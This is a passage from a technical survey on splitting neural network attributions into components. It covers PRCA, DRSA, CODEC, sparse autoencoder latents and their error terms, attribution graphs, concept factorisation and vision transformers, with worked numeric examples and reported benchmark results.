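So PRCA's first component can have a larger share than the whole layer, because the method moves evidence against the class into the remainder. The same happens in trained networks. Chormai and colleagues computed the directions separately for each class, using activations and responses from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. The average shares on validation images were:

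| | VGG16, relevance propagation | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 17.22 | 6.57 |
| First PRCA component | 13.63 | 44.69 | 11.29 |
| First PCA component | 1.81 | 21.81 | −2.22 |
| Best single channel | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With Shapley values, the first component's share is 2.6 times the total, and the remainder's is −27.47. Showing the component's map without the remainder's would hide a large amount of evidence against the class.

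The remainder can also contain errors in the attribution. Chormai and colleagues made imperceptible changes to photographs of Tibetan terriers that turned the ordinary relevance map into the map of an unrelated image but left the output nearly the same. Across 50 such photographs, the map of the first PRCA component stayed closer to the original map than to the false one. In the remainder's map, the positive part resembled the false map, and the negative part resembled features of the original with the opposite sign. When they included more components, the combined map approached the false one.

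But the directions with negative eigenvalues also carry useful information. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) used PRCA to find what a classifier needs to distinguish a few related classes, with the margin between the top class and the runner-up as the target. For a group of domestic cats, they projected a ResNet18's activations onto the leading PRCA directions and ran the rest of the network on the result. Accuracy rose as they added directions, then levelled off, and returned to its original value only when they included directions with negative eigenvalues.

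At first, only two of the cat classes reached a reasonable accuracy, and the others stayed near zero. These two classes had the largest margins, so they dominated the average that PRCA maximises. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues corrected this by adding two terms to the objective, which reward directions where the activations are large or the response is large:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|U^\top a\|^2\big] / \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|U^\top c\|^2\big]$$

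With these terms, about 100 directions were enough to restore the full accuracy. The setting $\beta$ controls how much the response matters, and values near zero give ordinary PCA. The extra terms change only which directions the method selects, so the formula for each direction's share stays the same.

### DRSA: several components of similar size

PRCA collects the evidence for a class in as few directions as possible. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), also from Chormai and colleagues, instead divides the whole layer into $K$ subspaces that are meant to capture different features. It maximises

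$$\mathbb{M}^{0.5}_k \; \mathbb{M}^{2}_n \big[\max(0, R_{k,n})\big]$$

where $R_{k,n}$ is the share of subspace $k$ at data point $n$, a single position in a training image. The symbol $\mathbb{M}^p$ stands for a generalised mean: raise the numbers to the power $p$, average them, and take the $p$-th root.

With $p = 2$, large values dominate the mean, so each subspace scores well if it has a very large share at some positions, even if it has none at others. With $p = 0.5$, small values pull the mean down, so the objective penalises a split in which one subspace takes nearly everything. Here are three ways to divide a total relevance of 16 between two subspaces at two positions:

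| Subspace 1 at the two positions | Subspace 2 at the two positions | Mean over positions for each subspace | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 and 8 | 5.66 and 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 8 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 2 |

DRSA prefers the middle row, where each subspace accounts for a different position. No formula gives the best matrix directly, so the method searches for it:

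1. Start with a random orthogonal matrix and divide its columns into $K$ blocks of equal size.
2. Change the matrix slightly in the direction that increases the objective.
3. Make the columns perpendicular again by replacing $U$ with $U (U^\top U)^{-1/2}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 iterations.
5. Run the search three times from different starting points and keep the result with the highest objective.

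The search took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels. With $K = 4$, the component maps for VGG16's "basketball" class marked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. For "zebra", they marked the body, the legs, the upper body and a mixture of other features.

The objective rewards balance, so if four components have similar shares, this is partly a result of the method and not evidence that the network relies on four features equally. The objective also counts only positive shares. Negative shares still appear in the final maps, but the objective does not reward grouping this evidence against the class in a meaningful way.

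### What the patch-flipping benchmark rewards

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods by patch-flipping on 50 ImageNet classes and seven scene classes. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels and filled each gap using the surrounding pixels. They then measured the area under the curve of the class score as patches were removed, where a lower area is better.

For PRCA, they left the network intact and ranked the patches by the component map of a single direction, out of 512 for VGG16.

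| Map used to rank patches | VGG16, relevance propagation | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, relevance propagation | ResNet18 on scenes, relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

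One PRCA direction located the evidence about as well as the whole layer. It did better than PCA or the most relevant channel in all six combinations of network and attribution method, although on ResNet18 the differences were smaller than the error, which was up to 0.42. On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction, and its first component had a negative average share.

On VGG16 with relevance propagation, PRCA beat the ordinary map, scoring 5.36 against 5.97 (lower is better). Chormai and colleagues suggest that, in the ordinary map, evidence against the class hides some mildly relevant regions, and that PRCA leaves out most of this evidence. But PRCA scored slightly worse than the ordinary map in four of the six combinations, so the improvement is not general.

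The experimenters ranked the patches separately for each of the four DRSA components. At each step, they removed every patch selected for any component up to that point.

| Components | VGG16, relevance propagation | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, relevance propagation | ResNet18 on scenes, relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (no partition) | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
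| Labelled concepts | 3.36 | 3.30 | – | 2.57 |
| DSA (activations only) | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

For VGG16, the labelled concepts are groups of channels that match the same human label, and for ResNet18 they are the directions of Zhou and colleagues. DSA is DRSA with the activations in place of the response vector.

DRSA had the best score or tied for it in every case, but comparing it with the undivided map exaggerates its benefit. On VGG16 with relevance propagation, random subspaces achieved 60% of DRSA's improvement over the undivided map. With Shapley values, they achieved 85%. Random subspaces may do well partly because several different rankings together remove more patches at each step than one ranking does. Comparing DRSA with other ways of forming four components is more informative, and its lead there is smaller. DRSA scored 2.81 against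 3.20 for DSA (lower is better), with an error of up to 0.20.

The test was designed to give higher scores to components that mark different places, and DRSA's objective favours the same property. This works for a basketball scene, where the ball and the court occupy different pixels. But the colour and texture of the red stripe on the flicker's head occupy the same pixels, so a split that separated them perfectly would produce two nearly identical maps and gain little on the test. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that DRSA finds separate relevant regions, but not that each subspace corresponds to one feature.

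### CODEC: recurring patterns of contributions

Both PRCA and DRSA learn their components for a chosen class or set of classes. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues look for groups of channels that contribute together across all of ImageNet. Their method, CODEC ("contribution decomposition"), starts with the channels' conductances. They computed these for the logit of the top-scoring class in a ResNet-50, using 10 steps along the path, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This gave one contribution per channel and image, and took about four hours for 16 layers on one graphics card.

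They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions of each layer. Its encoder turns an image's list of contributions $c$ into a longer list of loadings $z$, most of which are zero. A dictionary $D$ turns the loadings back into contributions, and training minimises the error

$$\|c - Dz\|^2$$

Each column of the dictionary is a mode, a list of non-negative weights showing which channels tend to contribute together. The standard version has three times as many modes as channels. It maps each loading to a value between 0 and 1, then sets it to zero if it is below 0.9, so a mode is in effect either present in an image or absent.

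On average, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions ($R^2 = 0.85$). Autoencoders trained on activations reached an average $R^2$ of 0.84, so contributions are about as easy to reconstruct as activations. However, a good reconstruction is not evidence that the modes are meaningful.

CODEC does not split the class score exactly. It has reconstruction error, and its modes cover only positive contributions, so they omit channels that oppose the class. Melander and colleagues leave negative contributions to future work. A channel can also belong to several modes, in which case adding up the modes' contributions would count it more than once.

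To draw a component map for mode $m$, they select its most heavily weighted channels and add up the gradients that pass through them:

$$C^{(m)}_i = x_i \sum_{c \in m} \sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}}\, \frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $h_{c,p}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$, and $x_i$ is a pixel. In one intermediate layer, two modes strongly associated with violins marked features such as shiny wood and hands, and marked the same kinds of features in images of other classes.

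The formula uses the gradients at the photograph, whereas the modes come from gradients along the whole path from the baseline, so the sum of a map may not equal the contribution from which CODEC learned the mode. If the output has levelled off at the photograph, a mode with a large contribution can have an empty map. Conductance maps would avoid this, but Melander and colleagues chose local gradients because they take much less computation. They also removed negative values, smoothed the maps and raised the contrast, so the pictures show where a mode acts but not how much it contributes.

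### Removing or keeping a mode's channels

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by removing channels from the network. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the mode whose loadings correlated best with the class and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode. In the ablation test, they removed the top channels, which should hurt performance on that class but not on the others. In the preservation test, they kept only those channels, which should maintain performance on that class and hurt it on the others.

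Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes from late layers eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, a broader category.

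Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did, and removing fewer channels was enough to disable a class. This is stronger evidence than the pictures because the experimenters measured an effect on the network. But the result is for whole classes, so it doesn't show that a mode's share is correct for a particular photograph. The experimenters also needed class labels to choose the mode.

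Melander and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, treating its image patches as positions and its hidden dimensions as channels. Contribution modes again allowed more targeted ablation than activation modes, but the effects were smaller than in ResNet-50. One reason is that a transformer's residual stream carries information around each attention and MLP layer. Removing one of these layers entirely reduced performance by only about 10%, so no group of its channels could have a large effect. Another possible reason is that summing over patches does not suit the way transformers organise information. For language models, the researchers have measured only how long the contributions take to compute.

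They also applied CODEC to small networks that predict how ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, respond to natural scenes. There, the target was how unexpected the cells' combined response was. Different modes drove the cells at different times, and the visual pattern a cell was sensitive to changed with the combination of active modes. The networks' hidden units correlate strongly with recordings from real retinal cells, so these modes suggest hypotheses that biologists can test.

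### Learning from contributions or from activations

CODEC, PRCA and DRSA all learn from how features affect the output. A simpler alternative is to learn components from activations and attribute the score to them afterwards. The formula for a subspace's share works for any perpendicular subspaces, so a split based on PCA adds up just as exactly. The disadvantage is that activations vary for many reasons unrelated to the target. A layer may respond strongly to the background of a photograph even if the background has no influence on the class score.

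The vision transformer gives the clearest evidence that the difference matters. Its activation modes correlated better with the classes than its contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the activation modes of token features (the vectors that represent the image patches) harmed other classes more than the intended one. A component can thus indicate a class well without supporting that class's score.

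In ResNet-50, contribution modes correlated better with classes, especially in the intermediate layers, although training used no class labels. This is less surprising given that the contributions are computed for the top-scoring class, so they already depend on the network's prediction. In the last layer, for example, each channel's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, which makes the contributions more similar across images with the same prediction. The ablation results are more convincing than these correlations.

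Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in language models in *Features that Make a Difference*. When they randomly perturbed a model's activations, the size of a perturbation only weakly predicted its effect on how accurately the model predicted text. The effect could vary by a factor of a thousand depending on the perturbation's direction. An autoencoder that only minimises reconstruction error can therefore neglect features with small activations but large effects.

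As a compromise, their autoencoder still reconstructs activations but uses gradients to help choose which dictionary items to activate. In GPT-2 small, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. Adding one of their dictionary directions to the model's activations raised the probability of the associated words, on average, more than five times as much as adding one from an ordinary autoencoder.

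The advantage of using the response is sometimes small. When Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues trained small classifiers to imitate larger ones within selected subspaces, replacing PRCA with PCA reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points in five of six tests and increased it by 2 points in the sixth.

Learning from contributions also has disadvantages. The components depend on the target, the attribution method and its baseline, so changing any of these may require new components. If the attribution method underestimates a feature's contribution, the learned components will probably underrepresent that feature, and tests based on the same attributions may not reveal the error. Components learned from activations don't depend on these choices and can be reused for many targets, which makes them a reasonable choice for exploring a network broadly. Contributions are better for explaining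 a particular output.

### Choosing the layer

The layer determines what kinds of features a split can find. Chormai and colleagues compared the channels of two VGG16 layers with a set of labelled concepts. Channels in the fourth block of convolutional layers matched 51 concepts, including 22 textures and 10 objects. Those in the fifth and last block matched 96, including 24 textures and 31 objects. An earlier layer is thus better for finding which textures the network used, and a later one for finding which objects it used.

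Melander and colleagues found that in ResNet-50's early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have equally large negative ones at others. Summing over positions can therefore give a very active channel a share close to zero. In later layers, each channel's contributions more consistently had the same sign, and fewer channels mattered for each image. Ablating CODEC's modes also became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the 16 blocks.

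The last layer is not ideal for every method either. If only averaging and a linear output follow the chosen layer, the target's gradient is the same vector $w$ for every image of a class. Using this gradient as the response, the PRCA matrix becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[a]\, w^\top + w\, \mathbb{E}[a]^\top$$

which never has more than one positive eigenvalue. PRCA then finds one direction with a positive average share and has nothing more to separate. This may be why its lead over PCA was smallest on ResNet18, where Chormai and colleagues used the last block. On VGG16, they used the fourth block for their main results. DRSA generally did better than DSA in the third, fourth and fifth blocks, so its advantage did not depend on this choice.

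### Choosing the number of components

There is no general rule for choosing the number of subspaces. DRSA returns as many as the user requests, whether or not the network relies on that many distinct features. With too few, a subspace may combine unrelated features. For example, four subspaces in a layer of 512 channels have 128 dimensions each, enough to hold several features. With too many, the reward for balance may divide one feature among several subspaces. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, and DRSA scored better than DSA in most cases, but this comparison doesn't show which number is right.

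CODEC is less sensitive to the number of modes as long as there are more modes than channels. With fewer, the modes became less stable. With five times as many modes as channels, more modes correlated with each class, but their sum matched the class no better. The extra modes were mostly redundant, so the number of modes is a poor measure of how many features a network uses.

Subspaces learned separately for two classes need not correspond, which makes the classes hard to compare. Chormai and colleagues therefore learned eight subspaces jointly from six kinds of butterfly. They linked a subspace to a species if the upper quarter of its shares for that species exceeded at least 85% of its shares for all the butterflies. Most subspaces belonged to a single species, such as one for the monarch's orange and black wing texture. However, one subspace responded to white dots on both monarchs and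 admirals, a similarity that learning subspaces separately for each species could easily have missed.

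## Using sparse autoencoder features, and the case of transformers

A layer with 512 channels can have at most 512 perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some of them must overlap, and the subspace methods cannot give each one its own perpendicular direction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes this overlap, called superposition, as a likely reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A model with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

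Suppose two neurons have to represent stripes, grass and wheels. The layer could use the direction $(1, 0)$ for stripes, $(0, 1)$ for grass and $(1, 1)$ for wheels. This works as long as stripes and grass rarely appear together. But the first neuron responds to both stripes and wheels, so its feature share mixes the two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can look for the overlapping directions. CODEC trained one on contributions, but the SAEs here learn from a layer's activation vector $x$. Each entry $f_i(x)$ in the encoder's long, mostly zero output is a latent, and each latent has a direction $v_i$ in the layer. The decoder adds up the active directions to rebuild the activation:

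$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Training rewards a small error and few active latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-70M, giving each SAE 64 times as many latents as its layer has dimensions.

### A latent's share and the error term

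Let $g$ be the gradient of the target with respect to the layer's activation. Raising latent $i$ by a small amount moves the activation by that amount along $v_i$, so the target changes at the rate $v_i^\top g$. The latent's share is its activation times this rate:

$$R_i = f_i(x)\,(v_i^\top g)$$

Taking the dot product of the SAE's equation with $g$ shows what these shares add up to:

$$x^\top g = \sum_i R_i + b^\top g + \varepsilon(x)^\top g$$

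The left side is the layer's total under Gradient × Input. The latents account for all of it except the parts that belong to the constant and the error term. For example, take the activation $(3, 1)$, the gradient $(1, 2)$, a constant of zero and two active latents:

| Part of the activation | Vector | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Latent 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Error term | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
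| Whole layer | (3, 1) | 5 |

The latents account for 3.5 of the 5, and the error term for the other 1.5. The reconstruction is good by the usual standard, because the error term has only 5% of the activation's squared length. The error term still carries 30% of the attribution, because training makes it short but does not stop it from pointing in a direction that affects the target. Olmo and colleagues found that small perturbations can have very different effects depending on their direction, which suggests that this happens in practice too. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error terms held 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

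A list of latent shares should therefore include the error term's share. Without it, a reader would credit latent 1 with 57% of the score (2 out of 3.5) instead of 40%. A single total for the error can also be misleading, because an error of +3 at one word and −3 at another adds up to zero. Reporting the error at each position is safer.

When the explanation compares two inputs, the integrated version of the share is more accurate. Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and take as their target the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If latent $i$ has the activation $f_i$ on the first input and $f_i'$ on the second, its share is

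$$R_i = (f_i' - f_i) \int_0^1 v_i^\top g(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

where $g(\alpha)$ is the gradient a fraction $\alpha$ of the way between the two activations. If all of a layer's latents and its error term move together, their shares add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. The constant drops out because it is the same for both inputs.

The plain gradient version needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all the model's latents. Marks and colleagues found it accurate in most of the network, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The integrated version, with ten steps, was much more accurate there.

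Like the subspace shares, these are not conductances. To compute a latent's conductance, a program can run the SAE on every dimmed image and multiply each change in $f_i$ by $v_i^\top g$. It must also include the contribution from changes in the error term, or the total will be wrong. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs may reconstruct very dark ones poorly, which would make the error term's share larger.

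### From latents back to pixels or words

A latent's share does not show which pixels or words activated it. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, take this second step in a language model that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They first give each latent an importance $\psi_i$, using a standard attribution method. They then pass it back to each number $u_k$ in the input's word vectors:

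$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_k}$$

Each term of this sum gives a map for one latent. The maps indicate which inputs the important latents are sensitive to, but they don't divide up the score. Suppose a latent has the activation $2u$, the input $u$ is 3, and the target rises at a rate of 1 with the latent. The latent's share is 6, but multiplying the share by the derivative gives 12. Keeping only the rate from the first step and multiplying by the input at the end gives the correct 6:

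$$R_{ki} = (v_i^\top g)\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_k}\, u_k$$

Computing this map takes one backward pass from the latent to the input, with $v_i^\top g$ held fixed. The map's total can differ from the latent's share because biases in the encoder and the earlier layers absorb part of that share or add to it.

The error term also needs a map. The latents, the constant and the error term add up to the layer's activation for every input. If every path from the input to the output passes through that layer, their Gradient × Input maps therefore add up to the ordinary map, and subtracting the latents' combined map from it leaves the error term's map.

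Mamalakis and colleagues found that an SAE alone did little to make attributions more stable, although they had expected its latents to help. One of their measures compares the change in an explanation to the change in the input, and lower scores are better. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, Gradient × Activation scored 5.61 with the layer's neurons and 5.63 with the latents. The score fell to 1.62 when they added a second network, trained partly on this same measure, that combines several attribution methods into one explanation. Without the SAE, the second network scored 5.05. The SAE therefore helped when combined with the second network, but that network produces a new explanation rather than splitting the original one.

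Tracing latents back to the input is especially important in vision transformers, where attention mixes information from distant patches. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. In one photograph, a latent they labelled "despair" was most active at an irrelevant background patch, but relevance propagation with the AttnLRP rules traced its activation to spilled pills. They also tested such maps by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the latent's activation recovered. It recovered faster when they ranked patches by AttnLRP relevance than when they ranked them by the latent's activation at each patch.

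These maps take the latent's own activation as the target. To get a component map, the analyst must still weight the activation at each position by the class score's response to it. The same is true of Grad-FAM, a version of Grad-CAM for single latents that Flovik (2025) introduced in *SALVE*. In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a photograph containing a church and a golf ball as "church". Grad-CAM mainly marked the tower, while Grad-FAM also revealed a latent that responded to the golf ball. The Grad-FAM map alone does not show whether that latent supported "church" or opposed it.

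### Tracing latents to earlier latents

An analyst can also attribute a latent to latents in earlier layers. Let $u$ be an earlier latent, $d$ a later one and $y$ the target. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect that $u$ has on the target through $d$ as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u)$$

where $u'$ is the earlier latent's activation on the comparison input. A correction is necessary when $u$ and $d$ both lie in the residual stream, because some of the influence passes through attention and MLP latents in between. If the full derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$ is 5 and the routes through those latents account for 2, the direct connection gets 3. Otherwise the graph would count the same influence twice.

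The latents and error terms with large effects, and the strongest connections between them, form a sparse feature circuit. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit contained latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, detect the start of the relative clause, or promote a matching verb. Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

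That comparison favors the latents because it counts each error term as one node, although the term is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance collapsed. It fell less when they removed only the error terms from the attention and MLP layers. The 86-node circuit they interpreted by hand was also incomplete, recovering only 21% of the difference between the intact model and one with every node ablated.

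A practical test gave stronger results. A classifier learned to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Ablating the latents in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task raised its accuracy for profession on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of cases in which its output matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

SAE latents are difficult to follow through an MLP layer, because each one usually combines many neurons with their own nonlinearities. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by using transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Like Ali and colleagues, they treat the attention weights and normalisation factors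 as constants. A feature's input before its activation function is then a simple sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An earlier feature with an activation $a_s$ of 2 and a connection $w_{s \to t}$ of 1.5 contributes $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ to node $t$. The earlier nodes also include the words of the prompt and the error terms. Drawing every contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph.

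For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They pass through features that promote each word's first letter and meet at features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because it holds the attention weights fixed. A feature can therefore have a share of zero and still affect the output, as with relevance propagation through the values alone.

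Error terms also limit these graphs, because no arrows lead into an error term and the trace stops there. In a representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for explaining the inputs of important nodes, was 0.80 for the first graph and 0.78 with a transcoder per layer.

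Adding the error terms makes the outputs match the original model exactly, but does not guarantee that the transcoder features interact as the model's own parts do. For example, the separate transcoders showed a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version merged that chain into features of a single layer. If the chain exists in the model, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents how the computation proceeds. The graphs still predict much of what happens in the model, since the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software for making such graphs for popular open language models.

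*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the method to transformers that generate images. Before any pruning, the contributions of features, error terms and inputs add up exactly to the chosen feature's input minus a constant. Each graph of these contributions explains one feature at one position and one step of the image's generation, and takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one graphics card. The graphs have about 10,000 nodes, so *DifFRACT* merges each feature's nodes across all positions. This preserves the total but can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

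For image classifiers, Kim, Han and Kwak developed Interlayer Concept Attribution. They rebuild an earlier layer's activations from a set of concept directions, run the network from there to a later layer, and measure how well the result aligns with a later concept. They then attribute this alignment to the earlier concepts. To choose an attribution method, they tested several on a ResNet50 by removing or adding the earlier concepts in order of attributed importance. Across 100 images, alignment fell most steeply when concepts were removed, and rose fastest when they were added, with Integrated Gradients, ahead of methods such as Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation.

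For a photograph of a house finch against a grey background, the resulting graph linked the class back through "bird chest" to an early concept for red, a color that covered only a small part of the picture.

The finding in favour of Integrated Gradients is useful but narrow. The test sets concepts to zero, and the Integrated Gradients path also starts with every concept at zero, so the test may suit this method better than the others. The attribution also leaves out the error term, because the network runs on the rebuilt activations. The concepts were the centres of clusters of activations, not SAE latents. In six of the eight layers that Kim and colleagues compared, their SAEs' error term was 1.25 to 1.90 times as long as the activation, so an SAE that returned zero would have had a smaller error. For the clusters, the ratio was between 0.37 and 0.69 across all eight layers. Other SAEs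 rebuild activations far more accurately, so the cause may be how Kim and colleagues trained theirs.

### Concepts from matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation also finds overlapping directions, but usually a few dozen for each class instead of thousands for the whole layer. It arranges activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per image or position, and approximates it as

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

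Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction, and the matching column of $U$ holds that concept's strength in every row. Both matrices contain only non-negative numbers, so concepts can add to an activation but never cancel each other. The formula for a latent's share also gives a concept's share, with the concept's strength in place of $f_i$. The error term again needs its own entry.

The factors have no names, and one factor may seem to mark different things in different images. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, therefore start from names in a method they call language-anchored decomposition:

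1. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
2. For each position in an image, a program draws a small red circle there and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches each concept. These scores become the fixed matrix $U$.
3. The method learns the directions $W$ that best rebuild the classifier's activations from those scores.
4. For a new image, it keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative concept strengths that best rebuild the activations.

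On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34, the method scored 0.902 for concept deletion, which measures how much removing the top concepts hurts the prediction (higher is better). Learning both matrices without the names gave only 0.507. FACE, an existing method that also fits its factors to the classifier's output, scored higher, at 0.939. So the names help the method find directions that matter to the classifier, but such directions can be found without them.

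Akash and colleagues calculate the percentage for each named concept from the size of its part in the reconstruction, without using the class score, so these percentages are not feature shares. "Crowd in the background" could make up much of a basketball photograph's activations and have no effect on the logit. Multiplying each concept's strength by the target's gradient along that concept's direction would correct this.

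A name can also fit poorly, as with Zhou and colleagues' "airplane" in a crosswalk. In photographs of skin lesions, concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly marked the lesion's border and not its interior, where the diagnostic patterns are. The deletion score was 0.418 for these photographs and 0.954 for photographs of the retina.

### Patches and the class token in vision transformers

Many vision transformers classify an image from a class token, an extra token that has no position in the image and collects information from the patches through attention. When Akash and colleagues applied their method to the patch tokens of one such network, ViT-B/16, reconstructing the activations from the concepts preserved 98% of the network's predictions, but the concept deletion score was only 0.02.

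Akash and colleagues decomposed the patch tokens near the end of the network, after the class token had collected much of the information needed for the prediction, and they left the class token unchanged. Removing concepts from the patches therefore had little effect, but this does not mean that the network doesn't use them. They warn that the score for removing concepts is not comparable with those for convolutional networks. The high score of 0.98 for adding concepts back is probably just as uninformative, since the class token could support the prediction before any concepts were restored.

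The maps are more direct evidence that some concepts are poorly localised. For an elephant, "large ears" covered the whole head, and for a crocodile, "cold blooded" marked the surrounding rock and water. Concepts defined by colour or texture, such as the "yellow peel" of a banana, were localised better.

A complete split has to include the class token's activations, because they carry information that bypasses the patch tokens. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE on the patches and another on the whole-image representation. They then learn a sparse matrix that predicts each whole-image latent from the patch latents. On images with labelled parts, the links in this matrix matched the known parts of each kind of object better than links based on how often latents occur together ($F_1$ score of 0.893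 compared with 0.714).

These links are predictions rather than attributions. A patch latent for wings may predict a whole-image latent for birds because the two occur together, even if the network computed the bird latent from beaks. Following the gradient from the class token through the attention layers to the patches would show how the network connects them.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of SAEs trained on patches. They often split a single concept, such as grass, among several latents, each with holes in its map. One cause is that the training objective treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the objective, so it does not favour one latent for a whole region over several for scattered pieces.

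Fragmentation does not change the total of the shares, but it can change their ranking. If grass contributes 6 to the score through three latents with a share of 2 each, and sky contributes 3 through a single latent, the sky latent ranks first. Someone who looked only at the top latent would wrongly conclude that sky mattered most.

Mencattini and colleagues propose Spatial-SAE, which divides each patch's latents into two groups. The first group describes what the patch shares with its neighbours, and the encoder estimates these latents from the neighbours alone. The second group describes the rest, such as edges and small objects. Training penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the first group and similarities in the second.

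They tested it on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. With one common type of SAE, the accuracy score of the best latent for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the score of a classifier trained directly on the labels. The latents also followed the boundaries of labelled regions more closely. Both improvements held for all four types of SAE tested.

The remedy has two drawbacks for attribution. It reconstructs the activations less accurately, especially fine detail, so the error term may account for a larger share of the attribution. The encoder also estimates the first group of latents from neighbouring patches, so tracing one of these latents back to the pixels leads first to the neighbours rather than to the patch where the latent is active. Mencattini and colleagues did not test how well the latents explain a class score.

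### Different latents from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents because each starts from random weights. Kim and colleagues cite this instability as another reason for using clusters, whose centres are averages of real activations. They also mention a proposal to stabilise SAEs by restricting each direction to a weighted average of real activations.

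A small error term does not rule out the problem. Suppose a second SAE rebuilds the earlier activation $(3, 1)$ from latents that contribute $(2.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Second SAE | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the same part of the activation and leave the same error, but they divide the score differently. The analyst cannot detect this difference from the reconstruction or the sum of the shares, so choosing between the SAEs requires other evidence. For example, the analyst could train several SAEs from different random weights and check whether latents with nearly the same direction and a similar share reappear.

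## Finding out what each feature responds to

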